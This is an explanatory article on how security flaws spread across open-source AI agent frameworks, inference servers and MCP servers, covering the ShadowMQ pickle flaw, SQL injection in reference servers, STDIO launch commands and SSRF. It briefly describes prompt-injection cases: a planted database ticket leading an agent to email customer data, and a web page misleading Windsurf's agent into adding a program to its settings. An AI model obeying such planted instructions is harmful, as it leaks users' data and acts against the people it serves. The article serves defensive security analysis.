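# How security flaws spread across open-source AI agent frameworks through shared code

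## Agent frameworks and four ways projects come to share a flaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent framework is software for building such programs. Many agent frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, install, copy or change their code. Security researchers often find the same flaw in several of these projects. One project may have copied code from another, or both may have installed the same package or followed the same design. Programmers who have never seen each other's work can also make the same mistake, and now a single AI model may have made it while writing code for both projects. The cause determines who has to repair the flaw and how many people have to be told about it first.

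### The parts of an agent

Suppose a public library wants an agent that answers staff questions from its loans database. A librarian asks it how many books were overdue at the end of November.

The developer who builds this agent can start from a framework. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines a framework as a library that a developer imports to build an agent, such as LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI. The scaffold is the code around the model in the finished program. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents (agents that read, write and run code in a repository), lists the scaffold's parts: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tool definitions, the record of what has happened so far, and the strategy for fitting that record into the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A developer can get much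 of this from a framework or write it by hand, and coding agents usually have hand-written scaffolds. Barbaste and colleagues examined roughly four million lines of code from eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and found none that imports a general-purpose framework when it runs.

When the librarian's question arrives, the scaffold sends it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model often runs outside the scaffold on an inference server, which is software that loads a model and generates text when other programs request it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveys this software under the name "inference engine" and leaves out LangChain, which belongs to the application layer above it. vLLM, a widely used engine, includes its own server. An application that needs both vLLM and ordinary web functions runs vLLM as a separate service,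 according to *Flama* (2026), a paper on a Python framework for such applications.

The model first replies with a request that names the database tool and supplies a query. The tool belongs to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources, such as databases. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the connection works. The AI application contains an MCP client, which first requests a list of what the server offers. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which runs the query against the database and returns the rows to the client. The scaffold adds the rows to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model then writes an answer for the librarian.

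An SDK (software development kit) is the official code for building on a protocol or product. The Model Context Protocol project publishes SDKs for several programming languages, so the library's developer does not have to write the message handling from scratch. An agent skill is a small package of instructions, often with code, that extends what an agent can do. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and optional scripts. The library might have a skill explaining that a book on extended loan does not count as overdue. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at the start, reads the full instructions when a question calls for them, and may then run the scripts.

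Only the software around the model accesses the database. It turns the model's text into a query or a command and runs it, so a careless line of code in the MCP server or the scaffold can let an outsider do whatever that software can do.

### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and CWEs

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. One of the gravest consequences is remote code execution, where an outsider can run commands on someone else's machine. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, a glossary page from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains that these identifiers let people be sure they are discussing the same issue. CVE numbering authorities, often the makers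 of the affected software, assign the identifiers.

A CWE identifies a type of weakness that can occur in any product. One example in OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* is SQL injection (CWE-89), in which outside text alters a database query. If the library's MCP server had this weakness, that particular flaw would get a CVE. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an earlier edition of the same rules, the CVE record should also give the CWE.

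Two projects can have flaws with the same CWE and nothing else in common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 security advisories that mention language-model software, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. It reports no new type of coding weakness specific to this software. Code injection appeared 24 times, command injection 22 times and SQL injection 11 times. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds its internal objects from data that an outsider may have tampered with, also appeared 22 times. Programmers made all of these mistakes long before agents existed, so finding SQL injection flaws in two agent projects is poor evidence that anything passed between them.

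### Four routes to the same flaw

A programmer who copies a file or function from another project also copies its flaws. Researchers call the copy a code clone, or a vulnerable clone if it carries a known security flaw from its source. The file's header may credit the original, for instance with a comment that the code is "adapted from" another project. If it doesn't, the projects' commit histories, the dated records of every change to their repositories, show which had the code first. Shared oddities, such as the same misspelt comment, are also evidence of copying. Similar text without dates or credits is weaker evidence, since both programmers may have pasted from the same tutorial. ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread between inference servers through copied code, is an example related to AI agents.

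Each project that copies flawed code has to fix its own copy. The maintainers of the upstream project, where the code came from, can fix the original but often don't know who copied it. According to *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026), when a project declares an outside package, its package manager tracks the package's origin, maintenance status, security problems and licence. Copying a file discards this information, and nothing restores it. Projects with risky copies adopted the upstream fix in only 47% to 84% of cases. In *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a study of reuse by copying, at least half of the reused files came from small and medium-sized projects, so an investigator who compares a suspect file only with well-known repositories can easily miss its origin.

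Evidence is much easier to collect when the shared element is a dependency, meaning a package that both programs install and call. Each project keeps a list of its packages, usually with version numbers, and the investigator checks it for the flawed version. But packages install other packages, so the flaw may be in software that nobody on the project chose. A flawed package on the list also does not prove that the program ever calls the flawed part. To fix the flaw, the package's maintainers release a corrected version, and then each downstream project installs it. CVE Program rules require a supplier that finds a vulnerability in an upstream dependency to notify the upstream supplier and let it assign the identifier first, provided that both are numbering authorities.

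Some programmers copy an entire package into their repository, a practice they call vendoring. They still think of the package as a dependency, but a new release that fixes a flaw does not reach their copy. Vendoring accounted for 88% of the 17,314 copying commits with a known CVE risk in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*.

Two projects can also have the same flaw without sharing any code, because both follow the same specification. To check for this, an investigator reads the specification to see what it requires, permits or omits, and looks for the same weakness in implementations with separate histories, preferably in different programming languages. The investigator then determines whether the specification can be implemented safely. If it can, the CVE Program requires a separate identifier for each known vulnerable implementation; if not, they all get a single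 identifier.

In that last case, whoever is responsible for the specification has to act. Repair typically means changing code, but it can also mean changing or withdrawing a specification, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2022). SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) reports that the responsible body for MCP is the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation to which Anthropic donated the protocol. The protocol's developers released a large revision on July 28, 2026. A revision alone does not make anyone safer, because the MCP SDKs adopt new revisions on their own schedules and the projects built on those SDKs adopt them later still.

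Designs also spread informally. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight coding agents over one quarter and found that Codex CLI had adopted, word for word, the terms that Claude Code's users use to attach their own commands to the agent's actions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format. No standards body would be there to correct a weakness in this kind of convention.

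The last way is for separate projects to make the same mistake independently. The evidence for this is mostly negative: the projects share no passages of code and no package containing the flaw, no specification would lead a programmer to it, and the commit histories are separate. This evidence is only as good as the search behind it, which can miss a copied passage that someone later rewrote. Still, separate projects do become similar without copying. In Rombaut's sample, every agent that lets the model act on its own has tools for reading, searching, editing and running code, and he attributes that kind of convergence to external constraints. Before comparing the agents, he removed near-duplicates, meaning agents that share a core codebase. Anyone who counts flaws across projects has to do the same, or one codebase is counted several times and a single mistake looks widespread.

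AI models make it harder to tell whether projects copied a flaw or introduced it separately. Two developers who ask the same model for the same function may get nearly the same flawed code, and their files will then look like clones even though neither copied the other. The commit history may or may not credit a coding agent. Even when no code passed between the projects, the two mistakes are not statistically independent, because one model produced both. Developers who use different models may be less likely to share a flaw. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarises a study in which different models had different blind spots among the CWE types. Whether a person or a model wrote the code, each project has to find and fix its own mistake, and the release of a better model does not correct existing code.

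### One flaw in ten projects

Ten open-source MCP servers might each let an agent query a database, and answer anyone who can reach them over the network without checking who is asking. This weakness is missing authentication (CWE-306). An outsider who tested all ten would get the same result each time, but the tests would not show how the servers came to share the flaw, and the repairs would have little in common.

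| Why all ten lack the check | First repair | What remains | CVE identifiers under the current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copied a start-up file from the tenth | The tenth project corrects its file | Nine projects learn of the flaw and correct their copies | One, which all ten share |
| All ten call the same flawed package | The package's maintainers release a new version | Ten projects install it | One, for the package |
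| All ten follow the same specification | Its authors add or require a check | The SDKs and ten projects adopt the revision | One if the specification leaves no safe option, otherwise ten |
| Ten programmers forgot | One project adds a check, which helps no one else | Nine more projects do the same | Ten |

The last column shows why counting CVEs doesn't reveal how a flaw spread. Ten identifiers could result from ten separate oversights or from ten careless readings of a sound specification. They could also result from copying, because a numbering authority that is unsure whether products share the vulnerable code should assign different identifiers. If nobody notices that nine of the start-up files were copied from the tenth, the public record will show ten unrelated flaws.

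Real cases can also combine these routes. A specification might make the check optional, an SDK might then ship with it switched off, and nine programmers might copy the SDK's example without reading it closely. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, so the SDK's maintainers would have a vulnerability to fix. But changing the SDK's default would not protect a project whose copied code sets the old value explicitly.

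### Which studies can detect which route

Case reports trace one flaw through file headers, commits and advisories. They can establish any of the four routes for the projects they cover, and they are the best evidence for a shared design, because finding one requires reading the specification. They cannot show how common a route is, because researchers write up the cases they find striking. To measure how common copying is, researchers compare files across thousands of repositories and count the matches. This method misses shared designs and may count similar code generated by the same AI model as copied. Surveys of package lists measure how common shared dependencies are.

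In controlled experiments, researchers test causes by putting flawed code within reach of programmers or coding agents, setting them a task, and checking whether the flaw ends up in the finished work. A positive result shows that copying can happen this way, but not how often it has happened in published projects. To study the repeated mistake, researchers give several AI models the same tasks and see whether the same weaknesses recur. They can use probability theory to calculate how much a shared cause raises the risk of common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from that one cause, but not to detect any of the routes.

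## Copies traced from project to project

In November 2025 the security company Oligo published *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), a history of a flaw its researchers had found in AI servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Modular, and the vLLM and SGLang projects. All six servers rebuilt program objects from network messages using a method that can run an outsider's code. Lumelsky named the pattern ShadowMQ and attributed it to copying between the projects. He had good evidence of copying for some of the six, but only a close resemblance for the others.

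### How a message can run code

A large language model often needs more than one graphics processor, so an inference server splits the work between several processes, which may be on different machines. The processes have to send each other messages, such as new batches of requests, and many developers use ZeroMQ, a free messaging library, for this. ZeroMQ carries bytes without interpreting them, so the sending program has to convert an object in its memory into bytes (serialization), and the receiving program has to rebuild the object from them (deserialization).

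Python's built-in pickle module handles both steps for almost any Python object without extra work. According to CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle file contains instructions for reconstructing an object as well as the object's data, and Python executes those instructions as it reads the file. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run code on the computer that reads it. This is harmless when a program reads only files it made itself, but it allows remote code execution when the program accepts files from any computer that can connect to it. The weakness is a form of unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), which also occurs in other programming languages.

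JSON, a common text format for data, avoids the problem because it can express only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple things. Someone can still put false data in a JSON message, but reading the message won't make the receiving computer run code. Using JSON takes some extra programming, since the receiver has to check the data and build the object itself.

The flaw therefore requires both a format that can contain instructions and a connection that strangers can reach, so a project can fix it by removing either one.

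### Six projects and their repairs

Oligo's search began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on language models. Lumelsky noticed that Llama Stack received ZeroMQ messages through a convenience function that applies pickle to whatever arrives, and that it did not check who had sent them. He reported this to Meta, which soon released a repair. When he examined other inference servers, he found nearly identical code in five of them. By November 2025 the six projects had got this far:

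| Project | Maintainer | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON in place of pickle, October 2024 |
| vLLM | vLLM project | CVE-2025-30165 | None to the old engine; a new engine without the flaw is the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | CVE-2025-23254 | Message authentication, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack in place of pickle, June 2025 |
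| SGLang | SGLang project | None | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None | None |

Meta and Modular changed the format. Modular's choice, msgpack, is a compact binary format that, like JSON, describes data and does not contain instructions.

NVIDIA restricted who can send messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code for each message and attach it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. This blocks senders who do not have the key, but it does not make pickle itself safer, so anyone who obtains the key or breaks into a machine that holds it can still send a message that runs code.

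The vLLM maintainers decided not to fix the flaw, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), although Oligo's timeline lists it as fixed. The flaw was in vLLM's old engine, V0, which they had already turned off by default, and they considered the necessary change fairly invasive. It affected only installations that split a model across several machines in a particular way, which they did not expect to be common. In these installations, secondary machines connect to a primary machine and receive its broadcasts, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025). The maintainers advised anyone with such an installation to keep it on a secure network. Most vLLM users were safe from the flaw once the new engine became the default, but anyone who chose to keep the old one on several machines still had it.

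Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve when Lumelsky published. It is a research framework, so fewer businesses may depend on it than on vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, but programmers can copy code from a research project as easily as from a commercial one.

### Who copied from whom

The clearest evidence of copying is the comment "Adapted from vLLM" at the top of the flawed file in SGLang. Lumelsky found that this file contained the same insecure deserialization as vLLM's. He also reports that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang for Max Server, but he shows no credit or commit for this, so the claim rests on his own comparison of the code. If he is right, some of the flawed code may have passed from vLLM to SGLang and then to Max Server.

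He gives no such lineage for Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve. Like the others, they combine pickle with an unauthenticated ZeroMQ connection, but copying is only one possible explanation. ZeroMQ's Python library includes a function for receiving pickled objects. Lumelsky notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions, and that ChatGPT and similar tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. Two programmers who each chose the easiest option in the library would write very similar code without having seen each other's work.

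The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, went further, describing the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack as "the root cause" and the others as the same logic spreading by reuse. This implies that all the copies descend from Llama Stack, which is known only to have been the first one discovered. Lumelsky's own phrase, "the same root cause", refers to a mistake, the careless use of ZeroMQ with pickle, rather than to a particular file. Neither publication gives commit dates, a credit or a shared oddity that would trace the copies back to Meta's code. Lumelsky's closing remarks do invite the stronger reading by attributing the whole chain to one project copying another, but his evidence supports that only for SGLang and, less firmly, for Max Server.

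The CVE records would not have revealed the copying. In November 2025 they listed four separate flaws in four products. Max Server had its own identifier, as the rules require when a numbering authority is unsure whether two products share the flawed code. SGLang, the project with the clearest evidence of copying, had no identifier.

### SGLang's unfinished repair

SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Lumelsky's analysis, but he judged their fixes incomplete. His judgment was supported in March 2026, when CERT/CC published three more pickle flaws in SGLang. A researcher at Orca Security had found them during an audit of inference servers. Two let anyone who could reach the server execute code on it remotely if the operator had turned on certain optional features. The third was in a script for replaying crash records, and an attacker would have to get someone to run the script on a doctored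 file. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

CERT/CC later published flaws of the same type in other parts of the program. One was in the scheduler for multimodal generation, the feature that handles images and other media as well as text. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on July 16, describes another in an optional backup system that accepted pickled messages over an unauthenticated ZeroMQ connection. CERT/CC called this flaw structurally similar to the earlier ones. For both flaws, CERT/CC had no patch to offer and no reply from the maintainers.

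Two weeks later, on July 30, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One was in a filter that the maintainers had put in front of pickle. The filter blocked a list of dangerous operations and let everything else through, but the list was incomplete, so an outsider could still run commands. A list of permitted operations would have been safer, because the filter would then refuse any operation that nobody had thought of. Another flaw let SGLang fall back on pickle when it loaded a model's weights from a public repository.

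By then the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the program. Operators could already turn pickle off for messages between SGLang's processes, but it was still the default on July 30, and no patches existed for the six new flaws. CERT/CC advised operators to turn pickle off and keep the server away from untrusted networks.

These may not all be further copies from vLLM, since they are in separate modules that may have different histories. A programmer adding a module to SGLang might have copied a neighboring one or chosen pickle because the rest of the program used it. The notes from CERT/CC identify the faulty components, but someone would need to read the commit history to learn how the mistake got into each. In any case, repairing one adapted file could not have removed the same practice from other parts of the project.

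### What an inference server exposes

Most of the ShadowMQ projects are inference servers, not agent frameworks. Llama Stack is the closest to an agent framework, since it also offers components for building agents. The developer of the library's loans agent might never have looked at the code of vLLM or SGLang, or known which of them was handling the agent's requests.

The agent would still depend on that server. An outsider who controls it can read everything the scaffold sends to the model, including rows from the loans database, and replace the model's replies, no matter how carefully the developer wrote the scaffold and the MCP server.

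NEAR AI (2026), a company that runs models and agents for customers, reported that on November 8, 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers and moved from there into other systems. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment. The attacker may also have been able to see requests that passed through the server that day, including some sent in a confidential mode. That mode runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which is meant to hide the data even from NEAR AI, but it did not help here because SGLang was running inside the protected area too.

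NEAR AI installed a fix on all its servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company did not give a CVE or the affected versions. The breach therefore cannot be tied to ShadowMQ, and the flaw may not have involved pickle.

### Anthropic's MCP reference servers

The next two cases are closer to agents because they involve MCP servers that connect an agent to a database. Anthropic published both servers as reference implementations, which are working examples for developers to study when writing their own. Both had SQL injection flaws.

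Programs send commands to most databases in SQL. If the library's MCP server looks up a borrower by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name someone types, the database receives a single string and has no way to separate the developer's SQL from the typed text. If the typed text contains SQL, the database may execute that too. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the typed values separately, and the database always treats the values as data. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has made this its first recommendation for more than a decade.

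Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes the flaw in the server for SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The server joined outside text to its SQL in this way. When an AI agent uses the server, the consequences can go beyond the database. In Trend Micro's example, an attacker submits a support ticket that adds a second, false ticket to the database, containing instructions for the AI model. An agent that later reads the false ticket may trust it because it comes from the agent's own database, and may follow the instructions. If the agent is allowed to send email, it may send customer data to the attacker.

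Anthropic archived the server's repository on May 29, 2025. Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the report "out of scope", and it planned no patch. People had forked or copied the repository more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and Trend Micro concluded that the flawed code was inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production.

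Trend Micro established that the flawed code was available in thousands of places, but its article does not identify any agent that was running a copy. The 5,000 forks include some made by people who wanted a different server, because Anthropic kept its reference servers together in one repository and a fork copies everything in it. Programmers also make many forks just to propose a small change or keep a copy, and never use them again.

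The second flaw was in the reference server for PostgreSQL, a larger database that many businesses use. The server was supposed to let an agent run any query that only read data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that an outsider could get around this limit and change or delete the data. Both flaws are SQL injection and have the same CWE, but neither is a copy of the other. The two servers had different code in different programming languages. The SQLite server mixed outside text into its own commands, whereas the Postgres server accepted whole commands and failed to restrict them to reading data.

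Datadog's timeline is unusually full:

- **November 19, 2024:** Anthropic released the Postgres server with the flaw in it.
- **November 27, 2024:** A security researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic. Datadog did not know of this.
- **April 1, 2025:** A Datadog engineer reported it again and supplied a patch.
- **April 9, 2025:** The engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, the maker of a code editor, which maintained its own fork of the server. Zed released a corrected version the same day.
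- **May 29, 2025:** Anthropic corrected the code in its repository and archived the server.

One fork received the fix seven weeks before the original project did. Someone who knew of the flaw also knew of that fork and wrote to its maintainers, which nobody could have done for every copy.

Anthropic's fix also did not reach people who installed the server as a package. The version on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, still had the flaw in August 2025. Anthropic had deprecated the package in July, which warns people against using it but doesn't stop them, and it was still getting 21,000 downloads a week. That figure is a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program. People who installed the package had the server as a dependency, so a single new release would have made the fix available to all of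 them.

Datadog advised people to stop using the server wherever the database had to be protected from changes, or to move to Zed's fork. It also recommended giving the agent a database account without write permission. That would have prevented the worst damage, but one user could still have disrupted other people's queries because the server reused its database connections.

Anthropic's defence is that nobody should have relied on this code. Trend Micro agrees that Anthropic clearly labelled the SQLite server as a reference implementation not meant for production, and Datadog says the archived servers were the ones Anthropic considered unready for production. A company that publishes an example with a plain warning has some right to stop maintaining it. But developers are meant to learn from a reference implementation, and they often do so by copying it. The warning in the original's documentation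 is easily lost when someone takes only the code. Anthropic also received the first report of the Postgres flaw six months before it archived the server, when the package was new and a fix would have reached most of its later users.

### Reading reports from security companies

Oligo, Trend Micro, Datadog and Orca all sell security products, and Oligo's report on ShadowMQ ends by describing how its own product would detect the flaw. Their findings still deserve to be taken seriously, because anyone can open the SGLang file and read its first line, and the affected companies confirmed several of the flaws by fixing them. The commercial interest is more apparent in how the reports describe the scale of the danger. Oligo counted thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly belonging to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and it is impossible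 to tell from an open connection whether the program behind it uses pickle. Neither Oligo's figure nor Trend Micro's 5,000 is a count of vulnerable systems.

Such a report can establish that code was copied when it names the source, the copy and something that links them, as Lumelsky does for vLLM and SGLang. In October 2026 OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed a critical case of unsafe deserialization in LMCache, which stores and reuses a language model's intermediate results. Although LMCache works alongside inference servers, the type of weakness alone does not justify adding it to the ShadowMQ family, just as it does not for TensorRT-LLM.

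These cases also don't show how often inference servers or MCP servers inherit flaws by copying. Lumelsky names the six projects in which his team found the flaw, but he does not say how many it examined without finding it. The flaw could have been in six of seven projects or six of sixty.

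## Design weaknesses that many projects share

Lumelsky could show that SGLang had copied from vLLM by pointing to a credit at the top of a file. When projects share a flaw because they follow the same design, there is no such credit, and people may disagree about whether the design is flawed. In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells software security products, announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the Model Context Protocol and traced about ten CVEs to it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended.

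### How an MCP client starts a local server

A client contacts an MCP server on another machine over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. A server on the same machine can instead use STDIO (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives to each program. The client starts the server, writes requests to its input and reads the replies from its output. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design*, a survey of MCP servers, that a server started this way runs with the local user's permissions and that outsiders cannot reach it over a network.

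The client starts the server by running a command from a configuration. In the library, the developer would configure the command that launches the loans database server, and the scaffold would run it each time the agent started. This gives nobody new power, because the developer could have typed the same command by hand.

Suppose the developer then adds a web page where staff can connect more tools to the agent. If staff can enter the launch command on that page, anyone who can open it can choose a program for the library's computer to run. This is a remote code execution flaw, even though no line of the developer's code looks wrong. If the page has no login, anyone on the network may be able to exploit it. The client finds out that the program is not an MCP server only after starting it, and by then the program has already run.

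OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several products that let outsiders influence this configuration. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, had a settings page that people could use without an account. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered users only network connections, but its servers still accepted STDIO settings. The code editor Windsurf let its AI agent change the settings file, so a web page written to mislead the agent could get it to add a program, which Windsurf then started.

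This case involves several of the four routes to a shared flaw. OX found the same behaviour in Anthropic's official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, which points to a common design more than to copying. FastMCP, a popular library for building MCP servers, and LangChain's MCP adapter both call the SDK's launch function unchanged, so the SDK is a shared dependency. But the developers of each product separately put the launch command on a web page, which the SDK does not do.

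### OX's figures

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* puts the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The announcement does not explain how OX estimated these figures, which measure different things. Downloads include repeat installations by automated systems, and a project that downloads an MCP library may never give outsiders access to its launch commands. The 7,000 servers are on the public internet, but a local server started through STDIO is not, so OX must have counted either MCP servers that use HTTP or the products that start local ones. If it counted HTTP servers, most of them may have nothing to do with this weakness.

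OX does explain how it got one smaller number. It used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. LangFlow had the flaw, but some of these installations may have been running a version or setup that OX did not test.

The CVEs are firmer evidence. OX lists ten affected products, each with a CVE, and reports more than 30 disclosures to maintainers. One CVE number appears beside two products, possibly by mistake, so the list has nine distinct numbers. Three of the ten products, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, had been patched when OX published. OX also ran commands on six live platforms, which is good evidence that those six were vulnerable.

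OX also counts malicious MCP servers as part of the same problem. Its researchers submitted a harmless test version of such a server to 11 online MCP registries, and nine accepted it. This is a serious weakness in the registries, but it has less to do with launch commands, because a malicious program can harm the person who runs it however it starts.

### The argument over a safer default

OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs in one of two ways. Developers would either fix the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or have to set an option whose name warned of the danger before accepting any command. Either change would make developers think about the risk while writing the code. OX argued that the present SDKs give no warning at that point, and that one change by Anthropic would protect every project downstream.

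Anthropic declined. OX Security reports that Anthropic considers the STDIO model a secure default and checking input the developer's responsibility. There is a good argument for this. The transport exists to start a program, and every widely used programming language has a function that does the same. When a developer passes untrusted text to that function, nobody issues a CVE for the function itself. Developers can implement the design safely by having the client take launch commands only from the computer's owner.

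The separate CVEs fit Anthropic's view, but they are weak support, because products that share flawed code can also get separate identifiers.

The best evidence for OX's argument is that many developers made the mistake, including some who had tried to avoid it. Letta's developers had evidently decided not to offer STDIO to their users, and a default that refused unlisted commands would probably have protected them. The developers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the restriction by using a permitted program that could start others.

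The Flowise case also counts against one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands inside the official SDKs. The list would have to leave out every program that can launch another, including the ones developers commonly use to start MCP servers. A menu of complete commands, fixed by the developer, would be much safer because users could not add anything to them, but it would rule out products whose selling point is that users can connect any tool they like. Developers of those products would turn on the option with the warning name and be no safer than before.

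OX also overstates how quickly a change would spread when it says that every project would be protected instantly, since each project would still have to install the new SDK. A safer default would mostly have helped developers who had not thought about the question. OX's cases suggest that there are quite a few of them, and a single extra line of code would have been little extra work for them. Even if Anthropic is right that its design is safe to use, it may have been wrong to refuse the safer default.

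### What has changed since April

The July 28 revision of MCP does not seem to have settled which commands a client may run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the revision removes server-initiated prompts and the stored session that began each connection, and requires OAuth 2.1, a standard way for a program to prove that a user has given it access. These changes affect how clients and servers identify themselves and what they send each other.

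The revision also moved in the direction Anthropic had defended. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it shifts security enforcement from the protocol to developers. Meiri, who manages AI security research at the internet company Akamai, drew the same conclusion before the release. Kale notes that the four main SDKs supported the revision by the end of the first day. A safer launch default could therefore have reached the SDKs quickly if the protocol's maintainers had wanted one.

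The maintainers fix what they accept as a flaw. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes a weakness that could let a malicious server redirect the sign-in process and steal credentials. Projects could get the fix by upgrading to version 1.30.0 or 2.2.0 of the SDK. The STDIO behaviour is in the same SDK, but projects that want protection from it have to write their own.

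### One flaw in five unrelated organisations

Server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918) affects projects that have no evident connection except MCP. Suppose the library's MCP server has a tool that fetches a publisher's web page, at an address the agent supplies, to fill in a book's details. If the server does not check the address, someone who can influence the agent can make it supply one inside the library's network, such as that of the staff payroll system. The payroll system would reject a request from outside the network, but this one comes from the server, which is inside.

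Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce the same flaw. In October he reported that Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired an SSRF flaw in an MCP server after hearing from him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Five MCP servers belonging to the US federal government still had open findings. Mohiuddin said these results meant his May argument was no longer a guess.

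Google's case is the best documented publicly. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the network addresses it contacted or restrict redirects, which send a program from one address to another. In its advisory, Google credits Mohiuddin, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and describes the fix, which includes lists of allowed and blocked addresses. Most of the detail about the other four cases comes from Mohiuddin.

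The JPMorgan case is the most informative about causes. The bank had forked its server, which searches documentation, from a project by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The AWS version never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's programmers introduced the flaw in their own fork. One of the server's two tools for fetching content checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, so someone on the project knew the remedy, but the other tool had no such check.

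JPMorgan's server was a fork, so its flaw could have come from the copied code. Somebody had to read the original code to rule that out.

### Testing Mohiuddin's prediction

If "all" means every team, the prediction was false from the start, because the AWS project did not have the flaw. A more charitable reading is that the flaw would keep appearing in unrelated projects. This is hard to refute, because no number of servers without the flaw would count against it, and anyone who keeps looking will eventually find another case.

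How much the five cases prove depends on how many servers Mohiuddin examined, a number he does not appear to have published. *I built the first security scanner for MCP servers* describes his month of work on mcp-safeguard, a tool for finding such flaws. In June 2026 he submitted a draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, which gives his name as Syed (2026), reports results only from test programs built to contain the flaws and leaves trials on working servers for later.

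Other people had already published rates for the flaw. *MCP-38* (2026), a March classification of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry analysis in which up to 30% of tested servers were vulnerable. In May the security blog Elusive Thoughts (2026) reported a scan by the company BlueRock in which 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers had the flaw. If a proportion *p* of servers have it, a researcher who picks servers at random and never misses a case needs to check 5/*p* servers on average to find five. That is about 17 servers at 30%, and about 71 at 7%, the rate in Padilla's July survey. An automated scanner can check either number, so anyone who believed the published rates should have expected Mohiuddin's five cases.

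His prediction would have been a real test if he had named, say, 50 unrelated servers in May and stated how many he expected to be flawed. A result near zero would have refuted it, as would finding that the flawed servers had all copied the same code. Some MCP servers may well have done so. Syed's draft cites public reports of SSRF in a server in the MCP project's repository of reference servers, which many developers copy from.

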